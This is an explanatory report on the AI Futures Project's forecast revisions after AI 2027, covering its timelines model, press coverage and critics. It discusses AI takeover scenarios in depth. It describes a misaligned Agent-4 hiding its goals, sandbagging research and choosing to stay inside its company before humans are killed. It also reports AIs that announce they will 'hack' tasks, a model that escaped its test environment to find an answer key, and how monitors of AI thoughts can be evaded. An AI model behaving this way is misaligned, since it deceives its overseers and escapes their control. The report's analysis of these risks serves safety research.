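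Another objection, from an online discussion of research taste, is that people develop taste by running experiments and seeing what happens. If AIs learn the same way, the shortage of computing power that holds back coding also holds back taste, and the feedback loop is weaker than it looks. AIs could overcome this limit by learning far more from each experiment than humans do, by reasoning for a very long time, or perhaps by studying the records of past research. The disagreement is about how efficiently an AI researcher could learn, and no existing measurement settles it. Kokotajlo wanted to give more thought to experiments that can't be sped up because each has to wait for the last. He expected little new evidence on takeoff within a year, and thought that arguments about how to model it mattered more than particular parameter values.

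Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated how an intelligence explosion might go based mainly on the yearly fall in the computing power AI needs for the same performance. The AI Futures Project thinks research taste is a better guide because it expects taste to drive any explosion. Epoch AI, a research institute, has argued that most of AI's value will come from broad automation of the economy rather than from research. Its model, GATE, includes the effect of economic growth on AI progress and gives AGI in 2034 with median parameters. Lifland manually adjusted his forecast towards a faster takeoff, partly to account for the same effect.

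Kwa built a model for METR to test what happens without an explosion driven by research taste. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and uses neither time horizons nor research taste. In it, AI automates a growing share of research but never all of it, so the work left to humans limits how much the whole workforce can do. If AI does half the work almost instantly, the workforce gets twice as much done, and if AI does 99%, the workforce gets a hundred times as much done. Research also depends on computing power, so if that stays the same, a hundredfold gain in labour makes research at most about five times as fast. Kwa assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was improving fivefold a year and AI could do between a quarter and a half of the work.

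Even so, the median date for 99% automation of AI research was in 2032. By 2035, most runs had research output 300 to 3,000 times higher. The dates depended most on how fast ideas get harder to find and how readily better AI turns into more automation, and 99% automation came after 2036 only when both were set to pessimistic values. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the project and described the parameters as educated guesses. The model also doesn't cover how long it would take to get from automated research to superintelligence. But its results don't support the idea that, if the taste-only singularity turns out to be wrong, AI research will stay mostly human into the late 2030s. Kwa expected any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down.

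## Why the December 2025 update gives no date for a takeover

The December 2025 update gives no date for a takeover because its model doesn't include one. The model follows AI research through full automation and on towards the limits of intelligence, with superintelligence as its last milestone. It has no variable for an AI's goals, whether developers can control it, how governments respond or who would win a conflict. The missing date is therefore not evidence that a takeover has become less likely. The April 2025 forecasts also stopped at superintelligence, and AI 2027's dates for the loss of control and the killing of humans came from its authors' judgment.

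The milestones measure only ability. The AI Futures Project defines TED-AI as an AI that, if dropped into the present day with a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. A superintelligence would have to do those jobs far better than the best human. An AI could pass either test whether it was obedient or plotting against its developers.

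The model can represent a war or a treaty only indirectly. A user who expects one can assume slower growth in computing power, which produces a later date for superintelligence. The result is the same whether the cause is a recession, a blockade of Taiwan or an agreement that gives researchers time to make AI safe.

Lifland has also built a very simple model of alignment for the group's next scenario. In it, the chance of alignment depends on how much computing power a company uses for alignment, compared with what it would use to go full speed, and on how well its leaders and alignment staff make decisions. He described the model in an interview with AXRP that came out in August 2026, but he recorded it while the group was still working on the scenario.

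A fuller version would simulate a company's progress step by step. At each step, the AI would have certain goals, partly determined by chance. The company's tests might detect a problem, and its staff would form beliefs about the AI and decide how to respond, such as by retraining it or switching to a safer but slower method. Lifland thought such a simulation wouldn't be very useful without a good way to estimate how likely the AI is to be misaligned at a given point, and how much each response would change that. He hadn't tried to build one, partly because it seemed very hard. Predicting a takeover date would require even more, including an estimate of how quickly a misaligned AI could gain power and when it would choose to use it.

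### "Basically the same sequence of events"

Kokotajlo's comments in the update go further than the model. He wrote that his intuitive sense of the next few years was "basically the same sequence of events described in AI 2027". He thought it might take a year or two longer, with some minor differences, such as a smaller lead for the top company. If every event came that much later, humans would lose their last plausible chance of control at the end of 2028 or 2029, and the killing would come in 2031 or 2032, but Kokotajlo gave no date for either event. He didn't mention a takeover in the passage or choose between the scenario's two endings.

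He also presented this as an intuition, and he had mostly deferred to the model when his intuitions conflicted with it. But that conflict was about dates, and the model couldn't have changed his mind about the AIs' goals or the politics because it doesn't cover them.

Kokotajlo called the smaller lead a minor difference, but Lifland told AXRP that a closer race would greatly affect the spread of possible outcomes. The team had put OpenBrain clearly ahead because OpenAI seemed to be ahead in early 2024, mostly because it had started using large amounts of computing power earlier. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing OpenBrain's lead would have affected the whole story.

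With a smaller lead, OpenBrain would find it harder to keep its best models secret. In the scenario, those models are often months ahead of anything the public has seen, and Lifland expected a closer race to narrow that gap. OpenBrain would also find it harder to slow down. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that in the better ending, the company deliberately uses up its lead over China to do safety research. A company only a few weeks ahead of its nearest rival has little lead to use up. Lifland added that American companies that don't trust each other would be racing one another as well as China.

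If several companies shared the lead, it would be harder for one AI, or one group of people, to control everything. Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that a misaligned AI at one of three equal companies might influence only a third of the government. Lifland wasn't sure the three would stay equal, because the government might choose a favourite, which could then overwhelm its competitors. In a fast takeoff, even a two-month lead could be an enormous advantage, and the leader might be able to buy its rivals' chips because it could do so much more with them.

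A closer race could also leave some companies with aligned AIs and others with misaligned ones. The aligned AIs might expose the others if they could prove that something was wrong. Lifland thought that if all the AIs were misaligned, they would probably be able to cooperate, but that this would depend on how similar their goals were. A smaller lead makes both of the scenario's endings harder to reach by the route it describes, because Agent-4 would have more rivals for influence over the government and OpenBrain would have less time to pause and examine Agent-4.

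### Why the authors expected misaligned goals

The takeover story depends on misalignment, and the team had no quantitative model of it. When Filan asked how they had decided that the AIs would be misaligned, Lifland said it was probably just the team's median view when they started. He was "generally confused about the chance that alignment would go well". The closest they came to estimating that chance was the AI goals forecast, which mainly lists goals an AI might end up with.

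Some of those goals would count as aligned. Kokotajlo thought an aligned AI would follow the written specification its company had trained it on, though he expected the AI probably wouldn't be aligned. Lifland was more inclined to think an aligned AI would have the goals its developers had intended. The specification and the intended goals can differ, because developers may not write down exactly what they mean.

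Lifland prefers to start with the goals that a particular training process could plausibly produce, then ask how well developers can narrow them down. Developers can change the training method or the data, test the AI and train away bad behaviour, or accept slower progress in return for a safer system. Filan contrasted this approach with two more confident positions. One is that deep learning generalises so well that AIs will probably learn the goals people want. The other is that almost all the goals an AI might have are unrelated to human ones. Lifland agreed that his approach assumed neither. It gives a reason to worry that training might leave an AI with the wrong goals, but it doesn't imply that misalignment is the default.

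The team worked out on a whiteboard how the AIs' goals might develop from there to a takeover. The early models aren't capable enough to be very dangerous. Training then rewards answers that sound good over answers that are right, so the AIs learn to flatter. Later they acquire drives towards outcomes that people don't want, and the company notices these drives but fails to remove them completely. A more capable AI reflects on its competing drives and tries to fit them into one framework, much as people do in moral philosophy. It ends up valuing knowledge and influence for their own sake, and then actively works out how to deceive humans. Lifland called the alignment techniques in the story an "existence proof" of something plausible, and was not at all confident that those particular techniques would be tried.

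Kokotajlo relied more on how existing AIs behave. He told 80,000 Hours that they often blatantly violated their companies' specifications. Some had written in their reasoning that they couldn't solve a problem normally and would "hack" it instead. AI 2027 had predicted this behaviour for 2026 or 2027, and he thought its early arrival might be good news because researchers would have longer to study it. He found AIs that pursue long-term goals much scarier than AIs that only try to score well on the current task.

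According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which Kokotajlo recorded in July 2026, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment. It then hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. This is strong evidence that a company can lose control of an AI during a test. It's weaker evidence for the story of Agent-4, because searching for an answer key looks more like an obsession with scores than a long-term plan. Kokotajlo worried that future AIs with longer-term goals would fail far more ambitiously.

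He also explained why companies might not be able to correct such failures one by one. An AI that understood its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so the worst failures might not show up in any test. Tools that read an AI's thoughts would help, but training against them is risky. If developers punish an AI whenever a tool detects thoughts of deception, they teach it partly to avoid such thoughts and partly to have them in ways the tool misses.

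In the next step of the story, Agent-4 succeeds in giving its successor the goals it wants. Filan asked why alignment would be easy for an AI if it is so hard for humans. Lifland accepted that the two problems were related. He recalled that in the story Agent-4 deliberately does some of its other research badly to gain time for this work. His main answer was that Agent-4 would put far more thought into the problem than human researchers could, perhaps a thousand times as much after adjusting for quality.

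Lifland also suggested that copying existing goals into a new AI might be easier than giving it different ones. Filan replied that copying a desire for power wouldn't be enough, because an Agent-5 that wanted power for itself might take it from Agent-4. In the scenario, Agent-5's goal is instead to make the world safe for Agent-4. Lifland was most confident in the argument from effort, but more thinking will help less if alignment takes experiments that nobody can speed up.

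### Why the AIs stay and then wait

Agent-4 stays inside its company instead of escaping, an idea that Lifland credited to Kokotajlo. An escaped AI might get caught, and people would rally against it. Even if it weren't caught, it would have little computing power, because the leading companies control most of the chips, and the AIs still inside those companies would soon surpass it. By staying, Agent-4 can win the trust of the company and then of the government, which puts it in a position to direct the most powerful people in the world.

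This argument is weaker for an AI that can't control what its successor will want. Staying would mean waiting to be replaced, so it might as well try to escape. Lifland thought this might be the strongest argument for escaping. He also mentioned "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years", a scenario in which an AI releases a biological weapon and gives vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. That AI doesn't need a fully automated economy before it attacks, because the surviving humans can work for it.

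Filan found it puzzling that superintelligent AIs would wait more than two years before killing people. Lifland said the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He admitted that waiting that long requires "a bit of a weird combination" of beliefs. The AIs must be very confident that humans won't take back control, but not yet confident that their own power plants and factories could keep them running.

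One argument for the AIs acting sooner is that the expansion of the universe puts a few more galaxies out of reach every year. Lifland thought these galaxies were too small a share of the available resources to matter. An asteroid or a solar flare could also upset the AIs' plans, but he didn't seem to think such risks would make them hurry.

The wait also depends on how quickly robots can build more robots. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a fully automated economy could in principle double every few weeks, since grass does so with only sunlight and a little water. Algae double in hours, though he wasn't sure larger machines could match them. He expected growth to start far more slowly, with human workers and converted car factories. So even if the date of superintelligence were known exactly, this stage could take much more or much less time than it does in the story.

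### Would they kill everyone?

An AI takeover doesn't have to end in extinction. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, though many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He thought that if events went as in AI 2027, the AIs could keep people alive, for example by moving everyone to Antarctica, and this would slow their construction only a little. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might therefore spare them.

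Lifland's second reason was that an AI might spare humans as part of an acausal trade with aliens who care about humans. In such a trade, the parties can't communicate but act on their predictions of each other. He could also imagine an AI scanning people's brains and then killing them because it considered human bodies a nuisance or a small risk.

Filan raised a more ordinary reason for restraint, from Guive Assadi, an earlier podcast guest. Assadi expects a world of many AIs with different goals, which would have to trade with each other and would need something like property rights. If humans are already part of that system, the AIs have a reason to leave them in it. An AI that helps kill obsolete humans and take their property sets a precedent that a better AI could later use against it. Filan thought this could work with as few as ten AIs, if each expected better ones to come.

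Lifland doubted that they would, because there are limits to intelligence. Filan replied that it might take ages to reach those limits. Lifland was more concerned that in a fast takeoff a few governments, companies or AIs might gain the power to decide the whole future at once. Any later trading system would depend on what they chose. Filan agreed that this concern made more sense if takeoff was fast. The disagreement therefore depends partly on takeoff speed, which the December model does estimate. Lifland's median for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, but he gave about a 20% chance to a takeoff of more than ten years. In a takeoff that slow, AIs would have more reason to fear their successors.

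### Does a later date mean a lower risk?

The chance of a takeover by a given year is the chance that superintelligence exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it leads to a takeover. This assumes that any takeover follows superintelligence almost immediately, as the loss of control does in AI 2027. The invented figures below also assume a 90% chance that someone eventually builds superintelligence.

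| Case | Superintelligence by the chosen year | Takeover if superintelligence exists | Takeover by that year | Takeover eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecast | 60% | 50% | 30% | 45% |
| Later forecast | 35% | 50% | 17.5% | 45% |
| Later forecast, extra time improves safety | 35% | 40% | 14% | 36% |
| Later forecast, takeoff is more dangerous | 35% | 60% | 21% | 54% |

In the second case, the chance of a takeover by the chosen year falls by more than two-fifths, but the eventual risk stays the same. In the last case, the risk by that year is lower than in the earlier forecast even though the eventual risk is higher. The December update revised the first column and gave no estimate for the second. The forecasters had come to think that the world had more time than they previously believed, but their revision didn't delay anything. How much the extra time helps depends on what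 people do with it.

Kokotajlo thinks alignment needs a lot of time. In the July 2026 interview he argued that developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart some training runs with a different design. Safer methods might also require more money, computing power or time, just as seat belts and airbags add to the cost of a car. He thought it was probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. He expected the work to take more than three months and probably more than a year, and thought even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for humans working alone.

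By that standard, the "year or two" in Kokotajlo's December comments is a small gain. He hoped that genuinely aligned human-level AIs could take over the research. He found it plausible that a billion of them, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years. Extra time after such AIs exist could be worth much more than extra time before, so a slower takeoff might reduce the risk more than a later start would, provided that developers could trust the AIs helping them.

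Kokotajlo thought delay could also make the eventual takeoff faster, because labs would build up more computing power in the meantime. In the December post, he wrote that the first methods to reach the critical level would probably use that power inefficiently. AI researchers could then make rapid gains by finding more efficient methods, with plenty of chips to run them on. This was a hunch he wanted to think about further, and the model's results suggested the opposite.

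He made a related argument in July 2026 about a pause that fails. Countries might agree to stop just before AI begins to improve itself, but keep building data centres. If the agreement then collapsed, they would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would have had without the pause. To prevent this, his group's 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes ways to destroy the new data centres if the agreement breaks down.

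The size of this danger depends on the reason for the delay. If chips keep multiplying while researchers struggle to automate their work, computing power accumulates just as Kokotajlo feared, but much less accumulates if money or chips are short. The December forecast moved later for both kinds of reason, so it's hard to say whether the later dates should raise or lower estimates of the eventual risk. The case for a lower risk is stronger if governments and companies use the time for safety work and limit the build-up of computing power, but the forecast doesn't predict that they will.

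### Kokotajlo's odds

Kokotajlo has given several figures for how badly things might go, and they cover different outcomes. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez asked him how likely humanity was to end up in "one of the good sets of worlds". He answered "Like 30% or so, 25%", and warned her not to take the number very seriously because he had no detailed model behind it. When asked earlier what a good future would look like, he had talked about rights, shared wealth and the danger of a few people controlling all the AIs, as well as alignment. The remaining 70–75% may therefore include futures in which AI obeys its owners and they keep the power for themselves.

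Rodriguez's written summary applies the 25–30% more narrowly, to the better future Kokotajlo had in mind. Rodriguez also writes that Kokotajlo expected the default path to lead to AI takeover and human extinction, because a superintelligent AI could pursue its goals better without people. This sounds more pessimistic than Lifland's view that a misaligned AI would probably leave at least some humans alive, but neither the interview nor the summary gives a separate figure for extinction.

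The December update gives no odds of catastrophe. The next figure comes from The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), a podcast episode dated 13 July. The title quotes Kokotajlo as giving AI a 70% chance of "going horribly wrong", but the episode's description changes this to a 70% chance of human extinction, which is a narrower claim. Speaking to Lawfare on 3 August, Kokotajlo listed five dangers of superintelligence in order of priority: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, the loss of jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons. The future could go horribly wrong in several of these ways without everyone dying.

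A 70% chance of disaster is close to what his 2025 answer implied. Both numbers were rough and the questions differed, so he may have changed his mind slightly, but the numbers don't suggest that the later dates in the December update had made him more hopeful. His clearest statement about AI takeover itself came two weeks after the podcast, in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) excerpted. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons, he said there was a real possibility that "our AIs will turn on us", and called it "more likely than not under current conditions", which included a race towards superintelligence. He put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if countries adopted Plan A, with about a decade of slower and more open development.

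## January 2026: the headlines, the "last technology" warning and what Kokotajlo said

Newspapers covered the December update within a week and mostly presented it as a delay to the apocalypse. The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) came out on 6 January and opens with Kokotajlo rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". But the forecast he and his colleagues had pushed back was about AI's abilities. According to the Guardian, AI would probably be able to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and the "new horizon" for superintelligence was 2034. The Guardian correctly noted that the forecast didn't include a guess for when AI might destroy humanity, but the model had no variable for a takeover, so it couldn't have produced one.

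Other outlets gave the missing date more emphasis. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), published on 7 January, Madeline Clarke called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" and wrote that the update, unlike the original scenario, did not try to predict if or when AI might destroy humanity. In *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, written for the business magazine Inc., Sheridan (2026) treated the model's omission as Kokotajlo's own uncertainty, reporting that he "doesn't know if and when AI will destroy humanity". Kokotajlo had given an interviewer rough odds of a good future the previous September, though he had not said when a bad one might come.

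Sheridan also wrote, wrongly, that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the story, OpenBrain has just built its Superhuman Coder that month, and superintelligence is eight months away. The AIs don't kill anyone until mid-2030, and then only in one of the two endings. The article also described Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as not entirely confident that the company could develop superintelligence, but his warning that "We may totally fail at this goal" was about building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, an earlier milestone.

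### The "last technology" warning

The starkest line in the January coverage, that AI could be the "last technology humanity ever builds", came from Fazl Barez, a senior research fellow at the University of Oxford who works on AI safety, interpretability and governance. People often wrongly credit it to Kokotajlo.

Anyone who read just the headline and first half of The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* had good reason to think that Kokotajlo, rather than Barez, had issued the warning. The headline continues "expert warns in 'doom timeline'", which suggests that the warning was part of the timeline and that the expert wrote it. The article's first sentence mentions "an expert" without a name, and Kokotajlo is the first person named. Barez doesn't appear until about halfway through, after Kokotajlo and the neuroscientist Gary Marcus.

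Barez told the Independent that "nobody really disagrees" among experts that if people fail to work out alignment and make AI safe, "it could potentially be the last technology humanity ever builds". He called it "an open question" how far off that outcome is and how likely. The headline leaves out both the condition and the word "potentially". An expert who puts the chance of such a failure at 1% could accept everything Barez said, so even a real consensus would be little evidence about the size of the risk. Barez's claim is much weaker than Kokotajlo's view that disaster is more likely than not.

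Barez disagreed with the timeline in AI 2027 and found it hard to put any dates on AI's development, although he thought the project started important discussions about reducing the risks. His main worry was the "gradual disempowerment of humanity", in which people lose the ability to think and act for themselves as they rely more on AI. For example, an AI that now drafts an email on request might later write it "according to its own values", send it and watch the inbox for replies.

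This kind of decline could happen through many small decisions to hand over work, each sensible at the time, without an intelligence explosion or a secret plan like Agent-4's. In AI 2027, officials also come to accept almost everything Agent-5 recommends, but Agent-5 is deliberately working towards that result. The process Barez described can begin with AI that drafts emails, so a later date for automated coding would do little to postpone it.

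### The "somewhat slower" post

Most of the coverage explained the December update with a post by Kokotajlo on X: "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario." The Independent introduced it as his explanation of the revision. But he wrote the post in November 2025, according to a record of past forecasts that the AI Futures Project later published, and the update came out on 31 December. The original post begins with "Yep!", which suggests that he was answering somebody. He added that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published the scenario and were now "a bit longer still".

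The date matters because corrections to the modelling were the main reason the model's dates moved later, while the post gives the impression that slow AI progress was. The post and the model were still partly connected, since Lifland was already using early results from the new model in November, when he moved his median for AGI to 2035.

### The correction of 27 January

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead responded on 27 January with a post on the AI Futures Project's blog. They wrote that articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror contained "substantial errors", and they also criticized the Washington Post. The Mirror had promised in its headline to reveal "exactly how long is left" until the end of humanity. In an online discussion of the correction, a member of the group said they had emailed all the publications and only one had replied,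 denying that anything was wrong.

Their first complaint was that the Guardian, Inc. and the Mirror had implied that the group was confident that AI would reach some milestone in 2027, which it never had been. The complaint applies more to Inc. than to the Guardian, which told its readers that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. But the Guardian's headline and opening sentence still present the December forecast as the delay of a firm date.

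The second complaint was that the Guardian, the Independent, the Post and the Mirror all compared 2027 with the new dates. The old figure was a modal year, while the new ones came from running the December model once with every parameter at its median value. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. The authors took some of the blame because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

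The third error was attributing the forecast to the wrong person. When these articles came out, the model's website used Lifland's parameters by default, and four of the newspapers treated the result as Kokotajlo's view, although a note at the top left of the page explained whose settings they were. The group has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default. His own forecast had changed less. When a reader of the December post described the shift in automated coding as one from 2027 to 2031, Kokotajlo replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that for him it was "more like from 2027 to 2029".

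The newspapers seem to have taken the 2034 date for superintelligence from that opening page, where it was the model's most visible number, but it wasn't Lifland's final forecast either. His median for AGI was January 2035, and his median for superintelligence, a higher standard, could not be earlier than that. The model's median for AGI, across many simulations with Lifland's parameters, was later still, around mid-2036. A single run with median parameters can therefore reach superintelligence two years before the median simulation reaches AGI.

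The Independent added to the confusion by reporting both "about a three-year delay to the process" and superintelligence in 2034 in the same sentence. The scenario has superintelligence in December 2027, so 2034 would be a delay of at least six years. The three-year figure resembles the change in the group's estimate for full coding automation, which was about three to five years.

None of the errors the authors list concerns the quotation from Barez. The correction gives the Independent article's full headline but doesn't mention that the expert in it was someone else.

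### How far the forecasters had moved

Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035. The AI Futures Project treats a bare year as the middle of that year, which makes the changes about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland. Its record of their forecasts goes back to 2018:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
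|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | about 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

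The earliest entries are rough medians that Lifland later derived from Kokotajlo's answers. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The November 2020 entry comes from a statement that there was "something like 50% chance that the point of no return will happen by 2030", which sounds more like a date for losing control than for AGI. The statement is the closest thing in the record to a takeover forecast, and it was made five years before the December model.

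Most of the change newspapers reported in January had happened well before then. Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2029 by August, after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Between November and January it moved by about half a year at most, and some of that may be rounding. Lifland's median hardly moved in those two months and may have become slightly earlier. The December update explained their forecasts in much more detail than before but changed little about when they expected AGI.

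Both forecasters moved their timelines later in 2025, but Lifland had spent most of the previous four years moving his earlier. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast was roughly what it had been in November 2020. Lifland's median was the same as in mid-2024 and 25 years earlier than his 2021 median. In 2021 he had discounted short timelines because he thought people who believed in them were more likely to go into AI safety. He changed his mind in 2022, partly because AIs had improved much faster than he expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

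### What the sceptics disputed

The experts in the coverage objected to different parts of the story. Malcolm Murray, who specialises in managing AI risks and co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian that many people had moved their timelines later as they realised "how jagged AI performance is". AI can do very well at one task and badly at another that looks no harder. Murray thought AI would need many more practical skills for something like AI 2027 to happen. He was objecting to the early steps of the story, in which AI goes from writing code to doing all of AI research and then surpasses people at everything else.

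Murray also said that people were starting to notice "the enormous inertia in the real world that will delay complete societal change". That inertia applies to a later part of the story, in which AI transforms the economy. It would delay the robot factories, and therefore the date when the AIs could survive without people. It would delay the loss of control less, because in AI 2027 that happens when Agent-5 has been in use for only a month and most of the world has hardly changed.

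Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, questioned how AI would gain power over governments and armies. Castagna said a superintelligent computer that works on military activity can't simply be fitted into strategic documents that people have compiled over 20 years. In the story, Agent-5 needs much less than that at first, because it gains influence by giving officials advice they choose to follow. But armed forces have procedures that limit what an adviser can change, however good the advice. Castagna's objection is a good reason to doubt that Agent-5 could go from advising the military to directing it within months.

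Kokotajlo's forecasting record supports both sides of this argument. In early 2026, Collier went through Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post with him for the magazine Asterisk (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier 2026). When Collier suggested that people with short timelines tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world, Kokotajlo called this a myth. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he thought the number was already in the billions.

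But he agreed that he had been too optimistic about new chip factories. He had also expected much more AI propaganda than there seemed to be. He usually explained this by saying that governments, companies and political parties had been slower to use the technology than he had feared, though by the time of the interview he was no longer sure. The public took up chatbots very quickly, while factories and perhaps institutions took longer. The later chapters of AI 2027 depend on factories and institutions, so this part of his record fits Murray's and Castagna's doubts better than his reply to Collier does.

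Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, was the harshest critic. He had called AI 2027 a "work of fiction" and some of its conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", without saying in these remarks which step of the story would fail. He was more specific about the timing. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he had argued from the start that the doomsday scenario would not come by 2027, and he was among the sceptics who claimed victory when the forecasts moved to about 2030. That claim was premature because 2027 had not yet begun.

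Marcus also complained that the United States was building national policy around a flawed timeline. This criticism doesn't depend on what the authors privately believed, because officials who took 2027 for a firm date could still have made bad decisions. The coverage contains little evidence that they did. The Guardian reported that the American vice-president, JD Vance, "appeared to reference" AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview when discussing the AI race with China.

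Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, told the Guardian that the term AGI made sense when AI could only play chess or Go, but means less now that systems are already quite general. The AI Futures Project partly avoids this problem because it defines TED-AI by what an AI can do.

### What Kokotajlo said about the stakes

Kokotajlo said very little in January 2026 about how likely an AI takeover was or what it would mean. Of the three posts on the group's blog that month, only the correction carries his name. It lists two beliefs that its authors had held in April 2025 and still held: that AGI and superintelligence will eventually be built and "might be built soon", so people should prepare for that, and that nobody could confidently name the year. The authors added that the speed of takeoff was at least as important to forecast as the date of AGI, though it got far less attention.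 They did not mention extinction or loss of control in that list.

eWeek reported that Kokotajlo saw the later dates as a narrow window for action, but gave no quotation. The nearest thing he is known to have written that month is the correction's call for preparation, which rests on the chance that superintelligence comes soon. It doesn't treat the later dates as extra time.

He said more in an undated reply to a reader of the December post. The reply is unsigned in the AI Futures Project's comments, but its writer gives "mine" as 2028 and "Eli's" as the early 2030s, which fits only Kokotajlo. He repeated his view from the update that AI 2027 was "still basically right", only about two years too early. The reader had asked about continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, which Agent-2 has in January 2027. Kokotajlo guessed that it might be mostly solved by January 2029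 or 2030. Some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, expected it in 2026, and he thought that if they were right, events were exactly on track for the original scenario.

The same reader considered an escaped AI the real danger. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a danger but was more worried about "the AIs that humans voluntarily hand over power to", because people might not realise those AIs were misaligned until it was too late. Like Barez, he worried about people giving power away. In his version the harm comes from goals the AIs have hidden, while Barez was also concerned about what dependence does to people.

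Kokotajlo gave no odds of a takeover in the Collier interview. Collier found parts of the second half of AI 2027 implausible and asked how much the success of the 2021 post should change that opinion. Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." AI 2027 covers fewer years than the earlier post but predicts more technological changes, including new AI designs and the intelligence explosion. He accepted that each extra layer of speculation makes a story less likely.

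Someone also asked the group online how its estimate of the chance of doom had changed since AI 2027. The reply, apparently from Kokotajlo or Lifland, was that bad news about governance and good news about technical research had roughly cancelled out over the past few years. Companies were going to build AGI more hastily than the writer had expected in 2022, with less competent people in charge and less room to make it safe. But researchers had made steady progress in understanding how AI models work inside. The writer thought they had a decent chance of building an honest AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and hoped it could solve the rest of the problem fast enough.

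## February to August 2026: earlier dates and a plan to prevent takeover

Between February and August 2026, the AI Futures Project twice moved its forecasts for automated coding to earlier dates, which roughly cancelled the delay that newspapers had reported in January. In July it also returned to AI takeover, which its December model had left out, with a long proposal for preventing it.

### Grading AI 2027's predictions for 2025

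In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the story, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Averaging the scores by category gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method, which they summarized as roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse guide.

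| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's revenue, at a yearly rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the prediction is used. METR's measurements at the 80% success rate were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the story's dates. They were growing only 0.66 times as fast as the team's published curve, because that graph contained an error. Computing power was mostly on schedule, though the two forecasters' best guess was that no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

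Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were also accurate. Agents that could book travel or order food appeared in mid-2025 but had trouble attracting users, while coding agents quickly became popular.

In AI 2027, takeoff begins at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, reaching that point would take about 32 months, so takeoff would begin in late 2027 and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75% of the predicted pace.

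Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, objected that the average obscured the most important number, the score of only 17% for AI research uplift, on which the intelligence explosion depends. He thought the 65% mostly reflected things with little direct connection to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point. Suppose, for example, forecasters believe uplift is 1.30 and predict it will rise to 1.60. Later they decide it was 1.05 at the start and has since risen to 1.35. Uplift has grown by 0.30, as predicted, but measured from the original estimate of 1.30 it has grown by only 0.05, a sixth of the prediction. Lifland added that nobody can observe uplift directly, so every figure for it is an educated guess. Newman thanked them and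 corrected his post.

Their reply answers the claim that uplift was growing slowly, but part of Newman's objection still holds. An intelligence explosion requires a high level of uplift, and uplift that starts lower reaches that level later even if it grows just as fast. In August, the group accepted that events really were behind schedule in this respect.

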